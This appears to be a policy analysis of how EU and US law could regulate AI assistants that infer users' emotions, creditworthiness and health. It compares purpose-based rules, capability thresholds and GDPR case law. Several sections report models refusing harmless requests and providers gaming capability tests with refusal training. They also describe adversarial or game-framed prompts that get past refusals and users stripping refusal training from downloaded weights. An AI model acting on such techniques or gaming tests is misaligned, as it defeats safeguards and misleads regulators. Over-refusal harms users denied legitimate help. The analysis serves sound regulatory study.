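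Agents that choose their own steps are harder cases. If a user tells a general agent to find a reliable tenant for a flat, it might search for the applicants' names, estimate their incomes and rank them, although nobody designed that sequence. Paragraph 75 requires the linked actions to serve "an intended high-risk purpose", and here only the user's goal implies one. If the agent's provider sells it for any task and excludes nothing, paragraph 12 treats that purpose as intended. If the provider has excluded tenant screening, only the user could have intended the purpose, and one instruction to an agent raises the same doubts as one prompt to a chatbot.

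More guidance on agents may follow, though probably not soon. According to Uuk, the Advisory Forum discussed AI agents and AI companions at its November meeting only as possible topics for future advice.

### Three providers of the same assistant

Three hypothetical companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell assistants built on the same general-purpose model. All three can assess from a bank statement whether the account holder is likely to pay.

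Alder's website invites people to ask its assistant anything, and its terms forbid only illegal use. On a plain reading of Article 3(12), the assistant is not high-risk, because Alder has never mentioned lending. Under paragraph 12 it is high-risk, because Alder has presented it broadly and excluded no lawful use, and anyone could foresee that a landlord or a small lender would use it to judge applicants. A bank that scores borrowers with it would be a deployer.

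Paragraph 297 of the draft would narrow Alder's duties by letting it limit its compliance to the high-risk purpose. But Alder would still have to meet the requirements for credit scoring, including data and accuracy suited to that purpose, and the same would apply to recruitment, exam grading and every other listed use that the assistant could foreseeably serve. Rewriting the website and the terms to exclude these uses would be far cheaper. If the Commission keeps paragraph 12, companies like Alder will probably respond mainly by publishing exclusions.

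Paragraph 12 also affects emotion and health differently from credit. If Alder's assistant processes the sound of a user's voice, the paragraph could make it an emotion recognition system as well, but a text-only version falls outside the entry for those systems. The paragraph can't make either version a medical device, because EU device law requires a specifically medical purpose.

Alder might also benefit for a time from the exemption for systems already on sale when the duties begin. The European Commission draft still sets the cut-off at 2 August 2026, and BSA asked for it to be moved to 2 December 2027 to match the postponed duties.

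Birch's terms prohibit using its assistant for lending decisions, but its website features a lender that "screens applicants in minutes". The assistant is high-risk, and would be even without paragraph 12, because Article 3(12) already counts promotional material as evidence of purpose. Birch can either remove the example and make the rest of its materials match its terms, or keep the example and comply with the high-risk requirements.

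Real companies may resemble Birch more often than they realise. DLA Piper notes that many general-purpose providers advertise their products for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decision-making, all of which touch areas listed in Annex III. A provider with a large sales team would have to check its presentations and customer stories as well as its terms.

Cedar's terms, manual, advertising and sales presentations all exclude lending, tenant screening and the other high-risk uses, and none of its examples contradicts these exclusions. Paragraph 12 requires concrete limits, so Cedar names the uses instead of referring to "high-risk activities". Its assistant is not high-risk, even though it is no better or worse at judging a borrower than the other two.

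A bank that nevertheless builds its lending process around Cedar's assistant becomes a provider under Article 25(1)(c), and Cedar does not have to give the bank the technical documentation. If a landlord uses the assistant once to judge an applicant, probably nobody has the high-risk duties, so the applicant must rely on data protection law.

Paragraph 12 makes the least difference to a user at home who asks one of these assistants whether they can afford a loan. Alder's and Birch's assistants are high-risk because a lender might use them to assess borrowers. The Commission leaves advice to the borrower outside the credit-scoring entry. If compliance covers only the high-risk purpose, neither company has to check the quality of that advice. The user might benefit if Alder or Birch improved the underlying model to meet its duties towards lenders. Cedar has no such duties, and its exclusions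 don't stop its assistant from answering the user's question.

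## Can providers keep a general model out of regulated uses?

A provider like the hypothetical Cedar can exclude lending in every document it publishes, and customers can still use its assistant to judge borrowers. To prevent this, the provider must get customers to follow its terms or make the model decline. Providers have had some success in training models not to guess a stranger's occupation or character from a photo or a voice. Credit and medical decisions are much harder to recognise, and the largest providers mostly allow them if a person reviews the result.

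### Bans and conditions

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban customers from inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The wording closely follows Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act and, like the article, doesn't mention biometric data. An employer that searches its staff's typed messages for signs of low morale would therefore break OpenAI's rules, even though the European Commission reads the Act as allowing it.

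Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans building or supporting emotion recognition in any setting, with the same two exceptions. But it permits analysis that people have agreed to, including in consumer apps they opted into, so a mood diary is probably acceptable. The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no rule on emotions, though it forbids monitoring people without their consent.

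For credit, insurance and medicine, all three companies set conditions instead of banning the use.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned everywhere, except for medical or safety reasons or with the person's agreement | No specific rule |
| Credit and insurance decisions | Allowed with human review | Allowed if a qualified person reviews them and the applicant knows AI was involved | Automated decisions that harm people's rights need human supervision |
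| Medical decisions | Allowed with human review | Allowed on the same conditions as credit | Same as for credit |

Anthropic's conditions are the most detailed. The reviewer must have relevant training or experience and the authority to change the recommendation. The conditions apply to setting a loan's interest rate and deciding an insurance claim, which the Commission's draft guidelines generally leave out of the high-risk class. They also apply to a landlord who uses Claude to rank tenants. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the requirements to outputs that consumers see, but the current policy makes no exception for a bank's internal tools.

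Google has relaxed its rule. An earlier version of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* banned automated decisions in these fields, with no exception for supervised ones. Google's terms for developers were stricter about medicine. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) barred developers from using the models in clinical practice, to provide medical advice or for anything that needs clearance from a medical device regulator, and the 2025 terms kept that ban.

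OpenAI has narrowed its rule on professional advice. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* quotes the October 2025 version, which prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement. Someone who asked ChatGPT about their own rash might have broken that version. The current rule applies to people who build or offer tools that advise others.

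Because these conditions permit the uses, they are not exclusions for the purposes of paragraph 12.

### Refusals, filters and account checks

Providers enforce their rules partly by training. After a model has learned to predict text, they train it further on examples of the responses they want, or reward it for giving them. When OpenAI prepared GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024, it trained the model to respond in two ways to questions about a speaker:

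- The model was to refuse "ungrounded inferences", which are conclusions the audio can't support, such as how intelligent someone is or their socioeconomic status.
- It was to hedge when asked about sensitive traits that audio can plausibly reveal. Asked about an accent, for example, it could answer that the speaker sounds British.

OpenAI's published examples of the two categories included neither mood nor health, although it was advertising the voice mode's sensitivity to emotion.

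A model can follow a policy without refusing a request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures "safe completions", which are responses that stay within the company's rules whether or not the model declines. For instance, a model asked about a symptom could list common causes and say when to see a doctor without giving a diagnosis.

Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. They can stop a response that training failed to prevent. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), on the company's newer voice models, describes filters that run during the conversation and can redirect or interrupt the model, play a spoken safety message or end the call.

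Providers also monitor accounts, which can reveal patterns that no single message shows. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse. Anthropic may warn customers, limit their access or close their accounts. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

### How often do models refuse to guess?

In OpenAI's 2024 tests, the released version of GPT-4o handled 84% of questions about speakers' traits as intended, up from 60% for an early version. The figure combines refusals with hedged answers, so in the remaining 16% of cases the model may have made guesses it should not have made, or failed to answer reasonable questions.

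*A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) tested the voice mode from outside OpenAI. GPT-4o gave almost no correct answers on some speech tasks that other models did well, and the paper points to the model's refusal training as an explanation. A low score on such a test can reflect a restriction on the model rather than an inability to make the inference.

OpenAI (2025) published a clearer test for images in the system card, or safety report, for its o3 and o4-mini models. The company showed the models photographs of people and asked questions that usually can't be answered from a picture, such as "what job does she have?" Some requests were adversarial, meaning they were designed to get past the models' training.

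| Share of responses that met OpenAI's standard | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded inference, ordinary requests | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial requests | 92% | 81% | 82% |
| Harmless requests answered, across all safety topics | 84% | 81% | 86% |

The models rarely guessed when asked plainly, but o4-mini did so in about one in five adversarial cases. The same report gives scores of 99% to 100% for "regulated advice" without explaining what the category covers, so the scores don't show how the models respond to someone who asks about their own symptoms or debts.

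Results also depend on which inferences a test includes. Galileo's *GPT-4V Safety Study Uncovers Visual Jailbreaks and Privacy Dangers* reports that GPT-4V refused every attempt to draw an ungrounded inference from an image. But it refused only slightly over half of the direct requests from Tömekçe and colleagues, perhaps because few of their photographs showed a person.

OpenAI's more recent reports include less about this kind of inference. The image tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) cover hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, and OpenAI used the same set of tests for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-Live, testers tried to get the models to identify sensitive traits, but OpenAI published no score for this testing. It published scores of 96% and 97% for "personal data" on two sets of difficult prompts, again without defining the category.

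By contrast, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks in a test, compared with 59% for its predecessor. It is reasonable to put more effort into preventing cyberattacks than into preventing guesses about a stranger's job. But outsiders can't tell from these reports whether current assistants make such guesses more or less freely than those of 2025.

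A small independent study suggests that models still infer a good deal from chats. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, Seki (2026) had 15 paying users in Japan ask ChatGPT to profile them. The prompt listed 18 items and told the model to answer "Not applicable" if the conversation didn't provide enough information.

GPT-5.2 Thinking offered an inference about economic status for 13 of the 15 users, and about personality and values for all of them. It offered no inference about place of origin for seven users, or about gender for six. Users gave 72% of its inferences one of the top two ratings on a six-point accuracy scale. But people tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves, so these ratings probably overstate the accuracy of the personality profiles.

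These users had asked about themselves, so the model had little reason to refuse. Still, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o not to guess a speaker's socioeconomic status from audio, and a later model readily made the same kind of inference from a user's chats. Such refusal training restricts particular requests and kinds of evidence, but doesn't rule out every inference of the attribute.

### Why regulated uses are hard to recognise

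A provider can usually recognise a request for weapons instructions from its wording, and can refuse nearly everyone who makes one because few people have a good reason to need the answer. But a tenant preparing an application and a letting agent about to reject one could both ask "Does this person's income look stable?" about the same bank statement. To tell these uses apart, the provider would have to know who is asking, whose statement it is and what the user will do with the answer. The chat may not include this information, and the user can lie about it.

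A provider that sells access to its model through other companies' software may see even less. A lender's program could ask the model only to list missed payments, then apply its own rule to the list to decide whether to lend. The provider would see requests that look like routine bookkeeping, but not the decision. Conditions such as human review are also hard to verify, since the provider can't tell whether the reviewer studied the recommendation or just clicked "approve".

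Monitoring works better for repeated use. An account that submits 300 different people's bank statements a week with the same instructions probably belongs to a business that has built a process around the assistant, rather than to a borrower. Monitoring would miss a landlord who makes a single request. It also requires the provider to examine conversations about people's health and money, which is itself an intrusion.

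Developers can't easily remove a general model's ability to infer emotion, creditworthiness or health. A model notices that a writer is upset, or that a salary has stopped arriving, through the same understanding of ordinary language and arithmetic that it needs to be a good assistant. By contrast, knowledge of how to make a particular weapon is specialised, so a developer can try to leave it out of the training data.

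Refusing to state an inference about a user doesn't stop a model from using it. The models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested rarely named a user's race when asked, but stereotypes still influenced the stories they wrote. Refusing can even leave the user worse off, because the user might have corrected a wrong guess if the model had stated it. Instructions in the prompt are also unreliable, as Weissman and colleagues found with medical advice.

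### What refusals cost

GPT-4V also powered Be My AI, a feature that describes scenes to blind and low-vision people. According to Galileo, the feature has more than half a million users. A blind person at a party might ask an assistant whether a friend looks bored or upset, which a sighted person could see. Answering requires inferring an emotion from a face, which is also what an employer would want a surveillance system to do.

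A model that refused both would deny the blind user information that everyone else in the room has. A description such as "she is frowning and looking at the door" would often be enough, and it would let the user draw the conclusion. But some users will want the conclusion too, as they might ask a friend for it.

Providers are not really trying to keep their models out of health uses. In the GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI argues that chatbots can help people understand their health and help professionals deliver better care. It tests its models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. GPT-5.5 scored 56.5 out of 100 after an adjustment for answer length, compared with 54.0 for GPT-5.4. Refusing more health questions would work against OpenAI's goal of making its models more useful for health.

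Anthropic requires a qualified person to review medical recommendations before they reach someone who might rely on them. It exempts general health information and explanations of a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given. The second exemption helps people who have seen a doctor. Someone who can't get an appointment may need help more, but Anthropic lists interpreting their symptoms as a medical recommendation. Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy how review works when someone at home asks about their own health.

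Its rule on credit deals with this problem better. A creditworthiness assessment needs a reviewer only if someone uses it for a lending decision, so borrowers can ask about their own creditworthiness. Lenders already have their own assessments, so refusing these questions would leave only the borrower uninformed. But the model can't always distinguish a borrower from a lender, so one trained to be cautious may refuse both.

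Models refuse harmless requests often enough to matter. In OpenAI's test, o3 failed to answer 16% of the harmless requests, although these were chosen to resemble dangerous ones. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgemental caveats.

### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run the model on their own computer. The developer then can't monitor accounts, and its filters work only if the person running the model installs them. Refusal training remains in the weights, but skilled users can weaken or remove it by training the model further.

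The developer can still set terms. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a set of downloadable medical models, forbids automated decisions in healthcare, finance and insurance. It is stricter than Google's current general policy because it has no exception for human supervision, but it is much harder to enforce because Google can't see what people do with a downloaded copy.

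Public weights can benefit the people whose information is at stake. A clinic can analyse its records without sending them to another company, and a blind user can choose a model that describes faces freely. Researchers can also examine what a model has inferred. But the same access lets anyone use a model to draw inferences from other people's data.

A bank whose usual assistant refuses to score applicants can switch to a downloaded model. The AI Act covers that case fairly well, because the bank becomes the provider of a system with an obvious purpose. But no company can notice when a landlord runs the same model on a laptop to judge one applicant.

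## Would regulating by capability work better?

Capability-based regulation would make a provider's duties depend on what its model can do, rather than on its advertising and terms of use. A landlord who runs a downloaded model on a laptop, for example, can ignore the developer's terms. The EU and several American states already regulate the most advanced models by capability, but mainly to address weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers. Incidental inference would need a new capability rule, and its threshold would be hard to set.

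### Existing capability rules

The AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, as amended to July 2026 and published online by the European Commission, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Recital 111, as published by Mishcon de Reya, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

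Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of parameters and the quality of its training data.

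Providers in this class must assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can use a voluntary code to show how they do so. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a provider identifies the risks before release, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that every signatory must assess:

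- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Manipulation is the capability closest to incidental inference, since a model that can infer which people are desperate is better able to pressure them. But a model can also infer that someone is ill or poor without manipulating anyone.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. A provider could therefore decide that large-scale inference of users' health is a systemic risk. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticized that draft for leaving discrimination and privacy off the list of selected risks, although the Act's recitals mention both. The four mandatory risks in the final version still include neither.

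A provider could also argue that the Act lets it leave inference off its list. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, but models well behind the most advanced can infer a person's gender or country, so this risk arguably isn't specific to the leading models.

The American laws are narrower. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Those developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack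 or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records that the governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and in November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

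Neither definition covers inferring emotion, creditworthiness or health. If a model wrongly advised landlords to reject a million tenants, the harm would be a million separate refusals, with no single incident of the kind the definitions require. Both laws require developers to publish a model's intended uses, but the 10²⁶ threshold applies whatever uses they list.

Other American legislation follows the same pattern. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act closely tracked the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best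 federal framework yet proposed but objected that it would override state AI laws too broadly. Such a bill could replace state rules on everyday uses of AI with a federal rule that covers only catastrophes.

### Compute is a poor guide to inference

Even if these laws covered inference, training compute would be a poor way to choose the models. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six operations for each parameter and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, and its developer, Meta, trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

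6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

This model falls below the EU threshold and far below the American ones. Yet Zaman and Garimella used it to identify most of their volunteers' countries from anonymised ChatGPT histories.

A model can also have a dangerous specialised ability without much training compute. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judged that ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, could make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier, but that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate it. ESM3 was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and it doesn't generate human language. The Commission's guidelines treat generating human language and training compute above 10²³ operations as signs of a general-purpose model.

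Qureshi and colleagues put the smallest ESM3 model, which anyone can download, at 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations. By the rule of thumb, that figure is over a hundred times too high for a model of its size and probably belongs to the largest version. If so, the smallest model is below even the 10²³ mark, which strengthens their argument.

A small model trained to score borrowers would also fall below a compute threshold, but a purpose test would cover it because its provider would have to tell lenders what it was for.

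Compute has practical advantages. SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A developer can estimate compute in advance with simple arithmetic, but has to train and test a model to know how well it infers depression.

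### A trigger based on accuracy

A more direct rule would impose duties on the provider of any model that infers a sensitive trait above a set accuracy. For a trait *t*, test material *D* and prompt *p*, the duties would apply if

A(t, D, p) ≥ τ

where A is the model's accuracy and τ is the threshold. Legislators would probably argue mostly about τ, but the choice of material and prompt can matter just as much.

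Suppose the threshold is 75%. Published results would then divide models as follows:

| Trait and material | Model | Accuracy | Covered at 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions, simulated chats | GPT-5.4 | 95% where it tried | Yes |
| Gender, ChatGPT histories | Llama 3.3 | About 76% | Barely |
| Income, Reddit comments | GPT-4 | 62.5% | No |
| Income, Reddit photographs | GPT-4V | 46.3% | No |
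| Income, simulated chats | GPT-5.4 | 38% | No |
| Emotion, lines from *Friends* | Qwen2.5-Omni | 57% | No |
| Gender, real chats | Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | No |

A trigger for mental health would cover GPT-5.4 and presumably the other leading models, but a trigger for income would cover none of the models in the table. Lowering the income threshold to 60% would cover GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but not the far more capable GPT-5.4. This result is weak evidence about how the two models compare, because both scores come from very few answers and the models were tested on different material. A law would need a common test for each trait, with many more people in it.

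The two small open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Llama 3.1 8B, would escape at 75%. A threshold of 55% would cover both, but it would also cover programs that do little better than guessing. Always answering "neutral" gets about 48% on the *Friends* test, and always answering "male" would have got 66% on the ChatGPT histories. A fairer measure would compare a model's accuracy, *a*, with the accuracy of always giving the commonest answer, *b*:

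(a − b) ÷ (1 − b)

This score is 0 for a model that does no better than the constant answer and 1 for a perfect model. Llama 3.3 scores about 0.29 on gender and Qwen2.5-Omni about 0.17 on emotion, so even the model that passed at 76% closed less than a third of the gap between the constant answer and a perfect score.

Correcting for guessing doesn't clearly separate language models from older software either. Llama 3.3 was hardly better than a conventional statistical classifier at inferring age, so any threshold low enough to include Llama would nearly include the classifier too.

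An accuracy threshold works even worse for rare illnesses. If 2% of users have an illness, a model that never flags anyone is 98% accurate, while a model that correctly flags 90% of the ill and clears 90% of the healthy is only 90% accurate. With a threshold of 95%, the law would regulate the first model and exempt the second, even though only the second detects the illness. The test would have to set separate minimum accuracy rates for ill and healthy people.

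An average score also doesn't show how arbitrary a result can be for one person. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) discuss models that have similar overall accuracy but make different predictions for particular people. They recommend training several comparable models and recording how often their predictions for each person conflict. If half of the models would approve an applicant and half would not, the applicant's result depends largely on which model the company chose.

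Frohnapfel and colleagues also note that the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy without fixing a metric, and that what is appropriate depends on the system's intended purpose. This makes sense because a guess about income that is accurate enough for choosing an advertisement may be much too inaccurate for refusing someone a flat. A capability trigger would need a single accuracy threshold for both uses.

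### Testing and gaming

If providers run the test, they have a reason to report low scores. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) calls this kind of problem "risk hacking" and warns that companies allowed to choose or apply the method for measuring risk could put their systems in too low a risk class.

An independent tester would need data from real people whose diagnoses, incomes or moods were known. Such data are scarce and sensitive. Zaman and Garimella had to pay volunteers for their chat histories, and they had income data for only a fifth of them. The EU would need similar data in many languages. If the authority published the test, the answers could end up in the models' training data, but if it kept the test secret, a provider couldn't check its own classification before release.

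A provider could also lower its model's score without making anyone safer, most easily by training the model to refuse. In tests by Tömekçe and colleagues, GPT-4V would have been exempt under a 75% threshold when they asked it directly, but regulated when they presented the request as a game. A law could count the best result from any prompt, but no tester can try every prompt, and users will keep finding new ones after the test ends.

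Another way is to add a filter that blocks the answers. Whether the test should include the filter depends on whether it covers the model or the system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers and dozens of official documents and finds the boundary between the two unclear. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface. By that definition, the filter is part of the system, so testing the system would give a low score even if the provider also sold the model without the filter.

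Sun and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, which built a face recognition service from up to three billion images, argued that its algorithm was a neutral component separate from its database. The provider of an AI assistant could similarly argue that its model holds no information about users because a separate memory feature stores that information.

A provider also produces many versions of a model during training and could release one that scored just under the threshold. A model that refuses to state an inference, such as a user's race, may still use it, and the accuracy test would miss that use.

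### Arguments for and against a capability rule

Despite these problems, a capability rule would have some advantages over a purpose test. The same duties would apply to the model behind Alder's, Birch's and Cedar's assistants, whatever each company wrote about its product. The provider of a voice assistant couldn't avoid the rule by deleting a claim that the assistant senses emotions. The rule would also cover functions that nobody advertises, such as suggesting that a user who mentions being thirsty might have diabetes.

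Regulating by capability could also prevent some harm by requiring tests before release. Such tests don't depend on complaints, which matters because people often never learn that a model has inferred something about them. A rejected tenant who doesn't know that the landlord consulted an assistant can't complain about its mistake.

The main objection is that the rule would cover almost every capable model. Hacker, Engel and Mauer raised it against the Council's 2022 proposal, and it is even stronger here because almost any useful model can infer from a person's writing that they are depressed or short of money. A capability threshold can single out the models that are dangerous for biological weapons because few models can give serious help with one.

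A rule based on capability would also ignore the context that makes an inference harmful or helpful. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act weighs possible harm to people's rights against the purpose a system serves. Their example is emotion recognition at work, which the Act generally bans but allows for medical or safety reasons. The same software may be used for surveillance or for medical reasons, so a rule that ignored purpose would have to ban both uses or allow both. It would also apply equally to an assistant that tells a blind user how a friend looks and one that monitors employees.

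How serious these objections are depends on what the rule requires. If it imposed all the high-risk duties on every model that could infer a sensitive trait, providers would face a large burden for uses that are mostly harmless. But if it only required providers to test how accurately their models infer such traits, overall and for different groups, and to publish the results, covering nearly every model would be an advantage, because providers publish little about this now.

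Requiring all providers of general-purpose models to test them and publish the results would be better than using an accuracy threshold. The duty is light enough to apply to every provider. A threshold would reward providers for scoring just below it and would exempt models whose inferences about people are inaccurate. The AI Act already makes these providers document their models, so lawmakers could add the test results to that documentation. Publication alone would do little for a tenant whose landlord never reads the results.

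### Combining capability with purpose

The AI Act already has separate rules for models and systems, but their makers don't have to exchange much information about what a model can infer about people. If model providers had to test for this and pass the results on, a bank that wanted to score borrowers with Cedar's assistant could learn how accurately the underlying model judged different groups. The bank would still have the high-risk duties, because it chose the purpose. This combination of model testing and purpose-based duties would help most when a company builds on another company's general model, and much less when someone at home asks an assistant a question.

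A second possibility is to regulate AI systems according to their foreseeable uses. Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines partly does this, but a provider can avoid it by excluding a use in its documents. A stricter rule would apply despite such an exclusion, as the 2026 ban on AI-generated intimate images does when the provider lacks adequate safeguards. But almost every use of a general assistant is foreseeable, and while a provider can block those images without losing much of value, blocking every judgement about money or health would make its assistant useless for many people.

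The rule would be more workable if it applied only when a provider had good evidence that a regulated use was common. Providers already monitor accounts for misuse, and one that found thousands of accounts being used to screen tenants would struggle to claim that this use was unexpected. It might then have to test its model for that task or stop serving those accounts. But the duties would begin only after many tenants had been screened. Providers would also have a reason not to look for such uses unless the law required them to check a sample of conversations, which would intrude on users' privacy.

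The Commission can also extend Annex III without a new law. Article 7 lets it add or change high-risk uses by delegated act, which it adopts itself but Parliament or the Council can block. As Gasiola and colleagues explain, the Commission must first find that the new use poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. Under Article 112, as adopted in 2024, it must consider every year whether the list needs amending.

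This power could close some of the gaps in the current list. The Commission might add software that decides health insurance claims, since Annex III already covers access to essential services, or software that searches employees' typed messages for signs of low morale, since the annex also covers employment. But Article 7 lets the Commission add only systems intended for use in the eight existing areas. It couldn't add a new area for AI companions, or cover an assistant that infers an employee's low morale while editing a letter. Either change would need ordinary legislation.

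The Commission has a similar power over the capability rules. Under Article 51(3), it can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks for identifying models with high-impact capabilities. It could in principle add a benchmark for inferring sensitive traits, but the high-impact category is meant for models that match the most advanced ones. So the ability to recognise depression from chat logs might count while only the leading models had it, then stop counting once downloadable models could do it equally well.

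## Can the law regulate the inference, or its effects, instead?

A rule can apply to a conclusion about a user, such as that they have diabetes, or to what someone does with that conclusion, such as refusing them a flat, regardless of what the provider intends or what its model can do. EU data protection law already restricts conclusions about some sensitive facts, and other laws apply when an AI system exploits people or influences important decisions. These rules cover some conversations that the AI Act's high-risk list leaves out, but they treat mood, money and health very differently.

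### How deduced facts became sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing special-category data unless an exception applies. The special categories include data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership and sexual orientation. "Processing" means almost anything a company does with data. The provider of a consumer assistant will usually need explicit consent because Article 9, unlike the rules on ordinary data, has no general exception for performing a contract or for a company's legitimate interests.

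Article 9's wording left it unclear whether it covered facts that nobody had recorded but someone could infer. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but it can reveal someone's sexual orientation.

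The Court read Article 9 as covering facts that someone can learn "by means of an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". The article refers to data "revealing" beliefs or ethnic origin but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" suggests a more direct link. The Court rejected this distinction because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and because a narrower reading would weaken the protection.

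Meta collected data about Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps and linked the data to their accounts. In a 2023 case about this practice (C-252/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data applies if the data allow someone to learn sensitive information, whether or not the company wants to learn it and whether or not it is correct. Under this rule, an assistant's wrong guess that a user has diabetes counts as much as a right one. Under the AI Act's purpose test, by contrast, the provider's intention largely decides whether the rules apply.

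The third case, C-21/23, began as a dispute between two German pharmacists, one of whom sold pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024) that customers' order details were health data, even though the medicines needed no prescription and a customer might have been buying them for someone else. It was enough that the medicine was probably for the customer, and the Court set no minimum probability.

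On this reading, a user who tells an assistant about constant thirst has supplied health data before the model replies, and the model's suggestion of diabetes is also health data. Article 9 doesn't list mood or finances, so a message about a bad week becomes health data only if it reveals something like depression. The judgement that someone can't afford a loan isn't special-category data, although the bank statement behind it may contain some. The GDPR's ordinary duties, including fairness and accuracy, still apply to that judgement.

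### Is every chat special-category data?

Mondaq's *Time to Rethink Your Sensitive Data Processing* argues that the Lithuanian ruling, taken to its logical conclusion, means almost any information could reveal something sensitive. European regulators had already disagreed about whether using a dating app reveals a person's sexuality. Barczentewicz's *The CJEU’s Decision in Meta’s Competition Case Part 2* concluded that the issue was still difficult for digital services after the Meta ruling. The objection is stronger for general models because they can infer more from less information. Eichstaedt and colleagues' model predicted depression from ordinary Facebook posts somewhat better than chance, and if any improvement on chance were enough to make data sensitive, every post would be health data.

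The rulings don't go that far. The items in those cases were a partner's name, a visit to a website on a sensitive subject, and a medicine with known uses. An ordinary reader could see how each linked someone to a sensitive fact. A question about the euro's exchange rate contains no such link, even if a model could find a faint statistical one. Courts will still have to decide how strong a statistical hint must be to count. They could sensibly start with what the provider's system does with the text. If it records "probably depressed" after reading someone's holiday plans, that record is health data however weak the evidence, because the Court has said that it doesn't matter whether the information is correct.

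Complete chat histories are more likely to fall under Article 9. The Court held in the Meta case that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban, unless an exception applies. A provider can't know before a message arrives whether it mentions an illness, and few people use an assistant for months without mentioning their health or beliefs. So although a chat about spreadsheet formulas is not special-category data, a provider that stores whole histories should assume they contain some.

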